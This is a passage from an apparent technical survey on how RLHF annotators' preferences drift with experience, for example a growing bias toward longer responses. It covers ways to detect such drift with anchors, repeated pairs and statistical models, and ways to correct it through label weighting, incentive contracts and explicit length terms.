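It is also unclear whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Stiennon and colleagues found in their 2020 project that excluding annotators with lower agreement rates did not help.

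### What labelling order could reveal

A reanalysis could sort existing labels by when annotators made them and look for a trend, but the strength of its conclusions would depend on what the dataset records.

| Information available | What a reanalysis could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Dates or batch numbers | Whether average choices changed | Whether the people or the pairs changed |
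| Annotator identifiers as well | Whether the same people chose differently later | Whether they were judging different pairs |
| Repeated pairs as well | Whether people changed their answers to the same pairs | Whether practice was the cause |
| Full work history as well | Whether people with more practice changed more | Whether something else, such as feedback, caused it |

PRISM and PluriHarms let researchers link ratings by the same person. PRISM includes some exact repeats, while PluriHarms has only similar prompts. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items, reworded versions or timing information needed to check for changes in annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, however, report that timestamps are often available, while identifiers are less reliably available and records of what annotators had previously seen are usually missing.

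Even with dates and identifiers, a change in the pairs over time can look like a change in annotators. Zamaraeva and colleagues, who studied annoyance at a phrase in research papers, presented their passages in random order, so a trend in their annotators' ratings would be unlikely to come from the passages. In RLHF projects, later pairs usually come from newer models, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend accounting for the topic of the prompt, the version of the model and any change in the instructions before treating a trend as a change in annotators.

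OpenAI's summarisation data are a promising place to start. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), the guide to the release, describes 64,832 comparisons. Its sample record contains a code for the worker, a batch number, a confidence rating and the name of the system that wrote each summary, but no date or work history. Researchers could use these records to look for the length habit that the original drift check might have missed. Let $p$ be the probability that worker $i$ chooses the first summary, and $\Delta L$ how much longer it is than the second. A simple model is

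$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=q+(\lambda_i+\gamma n)\,\Delta L$$

Here $q$ is a constant for each pairing of systems, $\lambda_i$ is the worker's initial preference for length, and $n$ is the number of comparisons the worker has already made. A positive $\gamma$ would mean that workers gave length more weight as they gained practice. Each worker has a separate $\lambda_i$ so that, if people who disliked long summaries left, their departure would not look like a change in those who stayed. If some workers joined later than others, researchers could also compare experienced and new workers within the same batch, which would help separate the effects of practice from those of new instructions given to everyone at once.

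The records also include workers' notes on what they understood from each summary, written before they read the post. Shorter notes in later batches might mean that workers were trying less hard, or only that they had learned to be concise.

Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of this kind for preference labels. A reanalysis of OpenAI's data would have to estimate $n$ from batch numbers, and it would miss any similar work that annotators had done before they joined. A positive $\gamma$ could also reflect what the researchers taught the annotators, who received more feedback as they gained practice.

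## How to detect drift in preference labels

A company that expects drift can plan for it before labelling starts and keep the records that published datasets lack. Textbook advice is brief. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists annotator drift as a common source of error in preference data and recommends only "calibration tasks; periodic audits". Examination boards, which worry about essay markers becoming stricter or more lenient, have worked out methods in much more detail.

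Drift is only one possible cause of a change in the average label. Different people may be labelling, the pairs may have become harder, the instructions may have changed, or the same people may be answering inconsistently. Each part of the design below rules out one of these alternatives.

### Building the monitoring design

The company first logs, for every label, who gave it, when, how long it took, how many comparisons that person had already done, and which instructions applied. The log should also contain the full text of both responses, not just the model's name, because a vendor can change what it serves under the same name, as Zhang and Esposito (2026) point out in *Reliability of AI Agents*. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would also log breaks, workload and other content the annotator has seen.

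With this log, the company can compare people with their own earlier labels and can also measure the effect of departures.

Software should then assign pairs to annotators at random within each batch. Otherwise managers might send the hardest pairs to veterans, and the groups' labels would differ because they had read different pairs. Hurried workers might create the same problem by skipping the longest pairs, so the log should include skipped pairs. The software should also randomise which response appears first. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that when the order is random, misestimating people's preference for the first item has an effect on the fitted scores that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

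Random assignment makes annotators comparable within a batch but not across batches, so comparing scores across batches can be misleading. Zhang and Esposito analysed reviewers' scores for 2,611 job interviews that an AI system conducted between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a much stricter one joined and took about half of the recordings. The average score stopped rising, but the two reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches, and after adjusting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that the system had improved by 0.53. They could make this adjustment because the reviewers' batches overlapped, but they had to assume that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant, which a drift check can't do.

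To provide a fixed point of comparison, the company can set aside several hundred pairs at the start as anchors and mix some of them into every later batch. If newer models produce closer pairs, annotators may split more evenly on the ordinary pairs, but their answers to the anchors should stay the same. Repeating exact pairs is better than repeating a type of comparison, which OpenAI did in 2020, because the responses within a type can change. Each annotator should see a given anchor only once, so that memory doesn't influence the answer. At 50 anchors per person per month, a pool of 600 would last a year. A large pool also makes the anchors harder to recognise, so annotators are less likely to label them with special care.

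Anchors go out of date. Responses from a two-year-old model may look odd beside current ones, and an annotator's habit that affects labels on new responses might not affect labels on old ones. The company can add new anchors regularly, as long as the old and new sets overlap for a few batches.

A small share of pairs should also go back to the same annotator weeks or months later. These repeats show how often annotators contradict themselves and whether the changes favour one kind of response.

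Finally, newcomers should label the same anchors as veterans at the same time, under the same instructions. For example, January's recruits might choose the short, correct response on 70% of anchors when they start. By July they choose it on 58%, while July's new recruits choose it on 66%. Experience can't explain the 4-point difference between the two groups of new recruits, but revised instructions could. The other 8 points are the gap between experienced and new annotators in July. This reasoning assumes that the two groups were alike when they started, so the company should keep its hiring and screening the same. It could also measure the effect of revised instructions directly by giving them to a random half of the annotators first.

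| Part of the design | Rival explanation it removes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Log of each annotator's history | People have joined or left | Enough people stay to compare with themselves |
| Random assignment | Veterans and newcomers see different pairs | The log includes skipped pairs |
| Anchor items | Pairs have become harder as models improve | Annotators don't recognise the anchors |
| Repeats to the same person | Answers vary at random | The first answer doesn't affect which pairs return |
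| Same pairs to newcomers | Revised instructions have changed everyone's labels | New recruits resemble earlier ones |

### How many labels a test needs

Suppose the share of anchors on which annotators choose the short, correct response falls from $p_1=70\%$ to $p_2=65\%$. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If all labels are independent, the number it needs in each period is

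$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.4375}{0.0025}\approx 1{,}370$$

The value 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. If 40 annotators each label 1,000 pairs a week, 1,370 labels is about 3.4% of one week's work.

But labels from the same person are correlated, so if each annotator labels $m$ anchors, the company must multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. The table again uses $\rho=0.05$ as an illustration and assumes that different people label in each period.

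| Fall to detect | Independent labels | 10 anchors per person | 50 anchors per person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% to 60% | 350 | 510 | 1,220 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 | 1,990 | 4,740 |
| 70% to 68% | 8,390 | 12,170 | 28,950 |

More anchors per person can't fully make up for a small workforce. With this correlation, forty people provide at most the equivalent of 800 independent labels, too few to detect a five-point fall. The company would need at least 69 people in each period.

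The company can avoid much of this problem by testing the same people in both periods. A person who has always favoured long responses then raises both averages equally, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. If people's relative leanings were perfectly stable, about 1,300 labels per period would be enough. More are needed if some annotators drift more than others, which seems likely.

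Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. A company that ran a separate test every week at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. A threshold of 0.1% per test would reduce that chance to about 5%, but the company would then need about 2,990 independent labels in each period to detect the same fall.

Gradual changes can go undetected even in large samples. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested a statistical method on simulated raters whose scoring changed in different ways. The method detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when those effects were very large.

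### Random switching and directional change

Repeated pairs can reveal drift with fewer labels than anchors require, because each annotator is compared with their own earlier answers. The number of answers that changed in each direction is what matters, not the total.

Suppose annotators judge the same 400 pairs in January and again in July. One response in each pair is clearly longer than the other, and in January the annotators choose the longer one in 220 pairs. The table gives two possible results.

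| | Unstable answers | Drift towards length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Longer response both times | 181 | 196 |
| Shorter response both times | 139 | 124 |
| Switched from shorter to longer | 41 | 56 |
| Switched from longer to shorter | 39 | 24 |
| Same answer both times | 80% | 80% |
| Longer response chosen in July | 55.5% | 63.0% |

Both groups have the same intra-annotator agreement, 80%. The 80 switches are almost evenly divided in the first group, but in the second, 56 of them go towards the longer response. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 times. This calculation is called the exact McNemar test. It ignores the pairs on which people gave the same answer twice, because these contain no information about direction. The drift is $(56-24)/400$, or 8 percentage points.

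The test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six changes, even if all of them go the same way. Zamaraeva and colleagues used it on an annotator who had changed only two labels to or from "annoying", so it could not have detected drift there. Detecting a five-point shift with 80% power takes about 620 repeats if people switch on 20% of pairs, and about 1,000 if they switch on 32%, because more random changes make the drift harder to see. These figures again assume independence, but one annotator with a new habit could account for most of the switches, so the company should also check that the direction is similar across people.

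The company can find drift where there is none if it chooses which pairs to repeat based on their first labels. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time in both months, with each choice independent of the last. To get a balanced sample, the company repeats 200 pairs on which they first chose the longer response and 200 on which they first chose the shorter. Annotators switch to the shorter response on 30% of the first group, or 60 pairs, and to the longer response on 70% of the second, or 140 pairs. The share choosing the longer response appears to have risen from 50% to 70%, although their preferences have not changed. In a random sample of 400 pairs, annotators would have first chosen the longer response on about 280 and the shorter on about 120, so about 84 pairs would switch in each direction.

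Examination boards often select essays for re-marking in this balanced way to include rare scores. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated this practice and found that it made ordinary paired tests raise far too many false alarms. Their remedy needs a second set of repeats, collected within the first period. Applied to preference labels, it would compare pairs that first received the same answer. If 70% of people who first chose the longer response choose it again after a few days, and 70% do so after six months, nothing has changed. In the simulations, this method raised false alarms only about 2% of the time, whichever way the researchers selected the essays.

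### Self-consistency monitoring

Repeats can also serve to check how carefully someone works. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose showing each annotator a random sample of pairs twice and counting how often the two labels match. Let $\eta$ again be the chance of careful attention, and $\delta/2$ the probability that a careful annotator nevertheless gives a different answer the second time. The probability of a match is then

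$$\frac12+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

The usual alternative is for an expert to label some of the same pairs. This works poorly when the choice is a matter of taste, because two careful people often disagree. If an annotator and an expert would each choose the first response in a pair with probability 60%, they agree on 52% of such pairs when the annotator is always careful and on 51.6% when the annotator is careful four times out of five. With self-consistency monitoring and $\delta=0.02$, the match rates are 99% and 89.2%, so 50 repeated pairs produce on average about 0.5 contradictions from the annotator who is always careful and about five from the one who is careful four times out of five.

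Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert would need to check to tell careful annotators from less careful ones. On three of four preference datasets, the expert needed 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reduce the error to a reasonable level, even when they knew exactly how often people in general would choose each response. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its pairs were clear-cut. A weekly check on someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week could therefore mean re-labelling several hundred. In simulations, self-consistency monitoring made fewer errors than the theoretical best for expert review over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with the most closely matched responses.

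The comparison depends on $\delta$ being small, but Liu and colleagues assumed its value instead of measuring it. The Prolific participants who re-judged AI responses after three days repeated only 68% of their choices. If all of them were careful, $\delta$ would be 0.64. A company that wrongly assumes a small $\delta$ will mistake indecision for carelessness. It would estimate $\eta$ at 0.71 from a match rate of 85% if it assumed $\delta=0.02$, but at 1 if it assumed $\delta=0.3$.

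A more basic limitation is that the method measures whether labels are consistent, not whether they are right. A veteran who always picks the longer response will label every repeated pair the same way and get a perfect score, while a newcomer who reads both responses and wavers when they are close will score lower. If pay depends on the score, the veteran earns the larger bonus. Reversing the order of the responses the second time would expose someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who always picks the longer response.

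The monitoring would detect a change while the veteran was acquiring the habit, but the company could easily misread the result. Suppose a careful annotator first chose the longer response on 55% of pairs and then began choosing it every time. On pairs shown once before the change and once after, the labels match 55% of the time, which gives an estimated $\eta$ of about 0.1, as if the person were clicking almost at random. The company could identify the habit from these pairs by counting how many of the switches were toward the longer response. Once both showings come after the change, the estimate returns to 1, and the company would need anchors that experts have checked, including pairs like the Berlin Wall one, where the longer response contains an error.

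### Adapting models of rater drift

Researchers in educational assessment have long used statistical models to separate a marker's severity from the quality of the work. In a many-facet Rasch model, the chance of a high score depends on the examinee's ability, the difficulty of the question and the severity of the marker. Versions that detect drift estimate each marker's severity separately for each day or session. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, applied this kind of analysis to a 2002 American examination in English literature and found that some markers' accuracy changed as the scoring progressed, while others began to use the scale differently. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets a marker's severity change from one examinee to the next and depend on how good the previous examinee was.

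Severity is the wrong quantity for preference labels, because a stricter view of both responses cancels out. What matters is the weight that annotators give to a feature. Extending the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator chooses response A over response B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\Delta r+\beta(t)\,\Delta f\big)$$

As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $\Delta r$ is A's score minus B's, excluding any change in taste. $\Delta f$ is A's value on the feature minus B's, such as how much longer A is. The annotator's experience, $t$, is the number of comparisons completed so far, and $\beta(t)$ is the extra weight an annotator with that much experience gives to the feature.

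The next table applies this to three pairs in which A is better by 0.4. Inexperienced annotators ($\beta=0$) choose A equally often in all three. The last two columns compare a learned preference for length with carelessness.

| Pair | $\Delta f$ | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.8$ | $\beta=0$, half the labels careless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A is one unit shorter (the Berlin Wall pair) | −1 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 54.9% |
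| A and B are equally long | 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 54.9% |
| A is one unit longer | +1 | 59.9% | 76.9% | 54.9% |

The pair of equal length helps distinguish carelessness from a preference for length, because only carelessness changes its result. Some models can represent only carelessness. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), for example, gives each rater a quality parameter, which can capture a change in how many random errors a rater makes but not a change in what the rater prefers. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) lets the items' scores change over time, so if it were applied to anchors, it would attribute a change in the annotators to the responses, even though their text has stayed the same.

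To estimate how $\beta(t)$ changes, the company needs labels on the same pairs from people at different levels of experience, and those pairs must differ in the feature. On a single pair, the log-odds of choosing A change between experience levels $t_0$ and $t_1$ by

$$\big[\beta(t_1)-\beta(t_0)\big]\,\Delta f$$

Subtracting the earlier log-odds from the later log-odds cancels the unknown $\Delta r$. For the Berlin Wall pair, the log-odds fall from 0.4 to −0.4 and $\Delta f$ is −1, so $\beta$ has risen by 0.8. The starting value of $\beta$ remains unknown, as Ferrara and colleagues' proof implies.

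If every pair appears only once, $\Delta r$ does not drop out, and the company has to estimate it another way. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French site that compares chatbots, gives each chatbot its own score and estimates the effects of length and formatting on top of these. But each score is only an average, so if a chatbot's longer answers are also its more accurate ones, some of the preference for accuracy will appear as a preference for length.

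The model suggested for OpenAI's summarisation data already gives each annotator a separate starting preference for length. A fuller version adds changes that affect everyone at once. For annotator $i$ judging pair $j$ on date $c$, with $p$ as the probability of choosing A, it becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\Delta r_j+\big[b_i+g(t)+h(c)\big]\,\Delta f_j$$

Here $b_i$ is the weight that annotator $i$ gave to the feature at the start, $g(t)$ is the change that comes with experience, and $h(c)$ is a change that everyone shares on date $c$, perhaps because of new instructions. Each person's early labels help estimate $b_i$. If everyone starts on the same day and works at the same pace, $g$ and $h$ can't be separated, because experience and the date advance together. They can be separated if new annotators join later, provided that people hired at different times start with the same average $b_i$.

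The weight on length can also change when the prompts change. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), responses one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points on average. This effect grew by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length and by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics. A company whose users began to write longer prompts might see $\beta$ rise and wrongly attribute the rise to its veteran annotators. It can avoid this mistake by estimating the change from anchors alone or by including prompt length and topic in the model.

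*RSI Arena* (2026), in which people vote between two AI answers, shows how uncertain such estimates can be. The coefficient on length was 0.169 (95% CI −0.036 to 0.370) in the first stage of voting and 0.394 (95% CI 0.242 to 0.559) in the second. If the two estimates are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it is only weak evidence of a change. Attributing any change to experience would also require knowing whether the same people voted in both stages.

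A straight-line fit could make a sudden change in $\beta(t)$ look gradual. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, the rate at which one annotator called passages annoying jumped between batches. A model with a steady trend estimated that the odds of this judgment rose 2.5-fold from the annotator's first label to the last, though the result was just short of significance ($p=0.07$). A company should therefore estimate $\beta$ separately for each batch before fitting a smooth curve, and compare any jumps with the dates on which it revised the instructions or gave feedback.

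## How to correct for drift

A company that finds drift has to decide what its labels should have been. If veterans choose the long Berlin Wall response 59.9% of the time and newcomers 40.1%, the company could correct the veterans towards the newcomers, do the reverse, or compare both groups with an outside standard. The right choice depends on why it asked people for labels.

### What the labels are for

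Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three purposes of annotation. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under evidence, they inform the designers about the facts or a community's views. Under authority, a representative group decides how the chatbot should behave, and its decision gives the designers a reason to act even if they disagree with it.

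The same change in a veteran can be an error under one purpose and an improvement under another.

| Purpose | A veteran's change is an error if | It is an improvement if |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have chosen differently | The veteran has learned what the designers want |
| Evidence about facts | The veteran overlooks more mistakes | The veteran catches more mistakes |
| Evidence about a community's views | The veteran tires of a style that the community likes | The veteran predicts the community's choices better |
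| Authority | Training or long exposure makes the group less representative | The represented public has changed its mind in the same way |

The use of experienced annotators is hardest to justify when their judgments are meant to represent those of the public. Someone who has read ten thousand chatbot responses may judge them better than most people do, but is no longer typical of them. A company that wants a representative decision should therefore recruit a new sample of people, even if its experienced annotators have become more accurate.

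The purpose also determines which checks make sense. According to Coyne, comparing labels with the designers' own answers suits extension, and measuring agreement between annotators suits extension or questions of fact. Neither check suits a company that wants to learn how a community's views differ or to let a representative group decide, because both count disagreement as a mistake.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own selection and checking procedures. For the Berlin Wall pair, the duration is a question of fact, while the preferred tone is mostly for the designers to decide. Whether a joke about the wall is offensive would depend on the community's standards. The company would still have to decide how much each answer counts in the final score, a problem Coyne leaves open.

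### Limiting exposure and adding newcomers

The simplest way to limit the effects of experience is to move annotators to other work after a set number of comparisons, but there is little basis for choosing that number. If habits form as quickly as the Setswana students gained speed, a six-month limit would come far too late. If habits take months to form, a short limit would remove people who had only just learned the instructions. Prolific gives priority to less active participants, which slows how quickly people gain experience but does not cap it.

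A company can instead keep its veterans and give more of the work to newcomers. This dilutes the effect of the veterans' bad habits, but also of their skill. Suppose a second pair has two responses of equal length, one of which contains a subtle error. Veterans choose the correct response 80% of the time, and newcomers 60%. The table shows how the correct response's lead in score would change on both pairs.

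| Pair | Veterans supply 60% of labels | Veterans supply 20% of labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Berlin Wall pair | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Equal length, subtle error | +0.94 | +0.58 |

Using more newcomers corrects the ranking on the Berlin Wall pair but loses over a third of the lead on the other pair. The company could send technical pairs to veterans and questions of tone to newcomers, but it would need to keep assigning some pairs at random to compare the two groups.

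Newcomers make mistakes too, and buyers already expect to discard more of the early batches, so constant turnover would mean paying for more unusable labels. An exposure limit can also make people less careful as they approach it. With only eight hours of work left, the annotator in the earlier example would risk losing 12 cents on average to save 75 cents' worth of time. Moving people to other paid tasks instead of ending their contracts would preserve some of their incentive to work carefully.

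### Recalibration and clearer questions

In recalibration, experienced annotators judge new practice pairs and receive explanations of the correct answers. OpenAI's researchers did something similar for their summary annotators in 2020. The pairs should test common habits, such as choosing the longer response. The habit should fail in some pairs, for instance because the longer response gives a wrong date, and work in others. If the longer response were always wrong, annotators might simply learn to choose the shorter one.

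Training changed labels in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game, so recalibration may too. But participants there also followed a rule they did not particularly agree with, so a successful session does not show that annotators' own preferences have returned to where they began. This matters little if the company wants people to apply its judgement to new cases. If it wants an independent decision from the public, recalibration defeats the purpose, because Coyne argues that training people with worked examples suppresses their independence.

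After recalibrating annotators, a company should test them on pairs they did not see in the session. Otherwise they might pass by remembering the answers, as people could with the familiar bat-and-ball puzzle.

Unclear questions can look like drift too. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked annotators to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a reader could take this as a request for the company's view, the community's view or a personal one. Annotators who begin with one interpretation may settle on another after months of feedback. More specific wording would give them less room to do so:

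- "Which best fits company policy?" asks for the designers' judgement.
- "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" asks for evidence about a fact.
- "Would the community find this offensive?" asks about other people's views.

Answering three questions about each pair takes longer, so an annotator judges fewer pairs. Specific wording also can't guarantee the intended change, since it worked for only one of the two rules in the driving game.

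### Paying for careful work

Better questions do not help if annotators have no reason to read the responses. Liu and colleagues analyse contracts that tie pay to how often a person gives the same label when shown a pair again. They compare two forms. A threshold contract pays a bonus to anyone who reaches a pass mark, while a linear contract increases pay steadily with the share of matching labels, $\bar A$:

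$$\text{pay}=w_0+b\,\bar A$$

As before, the expected share of matching labels is $(1+c\eta)/2$, where $\eta$ is the chance of careful attention and $c=1-\delta$ is close to 1 if careful people nearly always repeat their choices. Working carefully on every pair instead of guessing therefore raises expected pay by $bc/2$. With $b=\$20$ a week and $c=0.98$, careful work earns an extra \$9.80. But if careful people repeated only 68% of their choices, as the Prolific participants did after three days, $c$ would be 0.36 and the extra pay only \$3.60.

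Liu and colleagues measure how much worse off the company is than if it could observe carefulness directly. For $n$ repeated pairs, this loss shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\quad\text{(threshold)},\qquad \frac{1}{I\,n}\quad\text{(linear)},\qquad I=\frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}$$

where $I$ measures how much a repeated pair reveals about carefulness at the level $\eta$ that the company wants. Increasing the number of repeats from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to about 25% of its original size under a linear contract, but only to 44% under a threshold contract. No other contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate than a linear one. The loss arises because annotators dislike uncertain pay and the company must compensate them for it. For annotators who care only about their average pay, a linear contract removes the loss entirely.

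These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they do not show how real annotators would respond. They also depend heavily on how stable careful judgements are. If the company wants $\eta=0.9$ and $c$ falls from 0.98 to 0.36, it needs about 30 times as many repeats to keep the loss the same under a linear contract.

The contract discourages random clicking, but both it and the monitoring behind it reward an annotator who always picks the longer response. To discourage that habit, the company has to pay for correct answers on golden questions, including some where the shorter response is correct. Liu, Cai and colleagues select golden questions with a reward model and suggest that human experts then filter the selection. Those experts should look for questions whose supposed answer depends only on length. The researchers' experiment on Prolific did not test how much a bonus improves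 labels.

### Changing how much each label counts

A company can also correct labels that it has already bought by giving some of them less influence in training. The reward model's loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_i w_i\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of label $i$. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1.

A cap on each annotator's total weight limits the influence of people who label a great deal. If annotator $a$ supplied $n_a$ labels and the cap is $M$, each of their labels gets the weight $\min(1,M/n_a)$. Suppose six veterans supply 1,000 labels each and 40 newcomers supply 100 each. A cap of 200 reduces the veterans' share of the total weight from 60% to 23%, and the correct Berlin Wall response moves from 0.08 behind to 0.21 ahead. The cap would change nothing if the same 6,000 labels had come from 60 veterans with 100 each, so it protects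 against an unusual individual but not against a habit that many people share.

Reliability weighting gives more influence to annotators who seem trustworthy. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each annotator's contribution to the loss by a score for how consistent their choices are over time, across different wordings and across different orders. An annotator who always chooses the longer response would score well on all three measures.

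Other methods judge reliability by agreement. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate the true preference for each pair and every annotator's reliability together. If $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives label $k$ when the true preference is $t$, the probability of each possible answer for pair $i$ is

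$$\gamma_{it}\propto \pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave and $\pi_t$ is how common answer $t$ is overall. The program uses these probabilities to update its estimates of the annotators, then uses the new estimates to update the answers, and repeats until both settle. It discards pairs that it judges to be ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree.

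Huang and colleagues tested this on real labels, with two datasets, two base models and three training methods. The method improved the win rate in all 12 combinations on a benchmark that adjusts for response length, by 0.1 to 11.7 percentage points. On a second benchmark, it improved results in ten combinations and slightly worsened them in two. AI judges score both benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the chatbots came closer to what users want.

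In the dataset with 227 annotators, the method gave the lowest reliability scores mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, because it had too little data to estimate their reliability well. A company that used such scores without adjustment might give new annotators little influence just because they were new. The share of pairs judged to be ties also rose from 12% to 29%. On some of these ties, two groups may have held clear but opposite preferences.

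Two related methods share the reliance on agreement. *RE-PO* (2025) lowers the reliability of annotators whose labels conflict with the preferences of the model in training, even if it starts by assuming that almost everyone is reliable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight $w_i$ and models the chance of the observed label as

$$w_i\,p_i^{+}+(1-w_i)\,p_i^{-}$$

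where $p_i^{+}$ is the probability that the true preference matches the label and $p_i^{-}$ the probability that it is the opposite. Its estimates depend on most comparisons being reliable.

### Giving annotators their own terms

Weights can reduce an annotator's influence but can't describe how that person judges. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each annotator:

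$$P_k(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k[r(y_1)-r(y_2)]\big)$$

A positive value means that the annotator tends to agree with the scores, and a value near zero means that the labels carry no information. A negative value means that the annotator consistently prefers the worse option, so the program can reverse the labels and still learn from them.

The equation predicts the same labels if every score and trust value changes sign, so it can't by itself distinguish good annotators from bad ones. In practice, the program follows the majority. Hosseini and colleagues simulated four annotators 200 times. With three reliable annotators and one who always favoured the worse option, the program learned the correct direction in every run, but it never did when those numbers were reversed. Even with a reliable majority, it succeeded in only 36% of runs if its initial scores were large and random instead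 of zero.

A trust value is also a poor description of a veteran who favours length. Such a person looks unreliable on pairs where the shorter response is better and unusually reliable on pairs where the longer one is. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, allow for different standards by combining several reward functions:

$$r(y)=\sum_k g_k(y)\,r_k(y)$$

In robot simulations with labels from crowdworkers, this gave the best average results in each of three groups of tasks, though not on every task. But the weights $g_k$ depend on the robot's behaviour and not on who judged it, so the method has to use the same score for a veteran and a newcomer even when they disagree about the same pair.

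The length term from drift detection addresses this directly. Once the company has estimated how the weight on length, $\beta(t)$, changes with experience, it can remove the unwanted part and score responses with

$$r^*(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)+\beta^*f(y)$$

where $\hat r$ is the fitted score without any learned preference for length, $f(y)$ is the response's length, and $\beta^*$ is the extra weight that the company wants length to have. The purpose of the labels determines $\beta^*$. The company could estimate it from the designers' choices if annotators are extending their judgement, or from a sample of users if it wants evidence about users' preferences.

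### One dataset, three methods

A small invented dataset shows how much the method can matter. Nine veterans and six newcomers each judge 18 pairs. Fact checks, which the training program does not see, show that the shorter response is better in nine pairs and the longer one in the other nine. Each pair within a group of nine receives the same votes:

| | Veterans choosing the longer response | Newcomers choosing the longer response | Total |
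|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shorter response is better | 6 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 15 |
| Longer response is better | 8 of 9 | 4 of 6 | 12 of 15 |

Each newcomer judges 12 of the 18 pairs correctly, and each veteran judges 11 correctly.

Majority vote chooses the longer response every time, so it gets nine pairs right and nine wrong.

Reliability weighting makes the wrong answers look more certain. For simplicity, suppose each person has a single reliability score and the calculation starts from the majority's answers. Every veteran agrees with the majority on 14 pairs (78%), while every newcomer agrees on nine (50%), which is chance. Each person's vote is weighted in proportion to $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is their estimated reliability, so a veteran's vote gets 1.25 and a newcomer's gets 0. After the estimates settle, the calculation gives a 97% probability that the longer response is better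 in the pairs where the vote was 8 to 7. The newcomers are more accurate, but their votes count for almost nothing because they disagreed with a habit that most annotators shared.

Huang and colleagues' adjustment for disagreement would reduce the damage only slightly, because the reward model would still learn from the wrong choice. With its scaling constant set to 1, the adjustment would give these nine pairs a training weight of about 0.51, compared with 0.66 for the other nine.

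The third method adds an experience-dependent length term. For pair $j$, the log-odds of choosing the longer response are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\Delta r_j+\beta\,v$$

where $\Delta r_j$ is how much better the longer response is, and $v$ is 1 for veterans and 0 for newcomers. The fit is exact, because the data were built to follow this model. It gives $\beta=\log 4\approx1.39$ and puts the better response ahead by 0.69 in every pair.

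| Method | Shorter response is better | Longer response is better | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Majority vote | Chooses longer, 8 to 7 | Chooses longer, 12 to 3 | 9 of 18 |
| Reliability weighting | Chooses longer, 97% sure | Chooses longer, over 99% sure | 9 of 18 |
| Length term for veterans | Chooses shorter, by 0.69 | Chooses longer, by 0.69 | 18 of 18 |

The length term succeeds because the model is built on the assumption that newcomers value length correctly. If the assumption were instead that veterans are right and newcomers undervalue length by 1.39, the model would fit the same votes equally well but would put the longer response ahead in all 18 pairs. Fact-checking even a few pairs would help decide between the two assumptions, but collecting more labels from the same people would not.

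### Discounting old labels

If preferences change over time, the newest labels may be the most useful. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give a label from time $t_i$ the weight

$$w_i=\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a label loses half its weight about every 13.5 time steps. The same weights work in a reward model or in DPO, and Son and colleagues call the DPO version NS-DPO.

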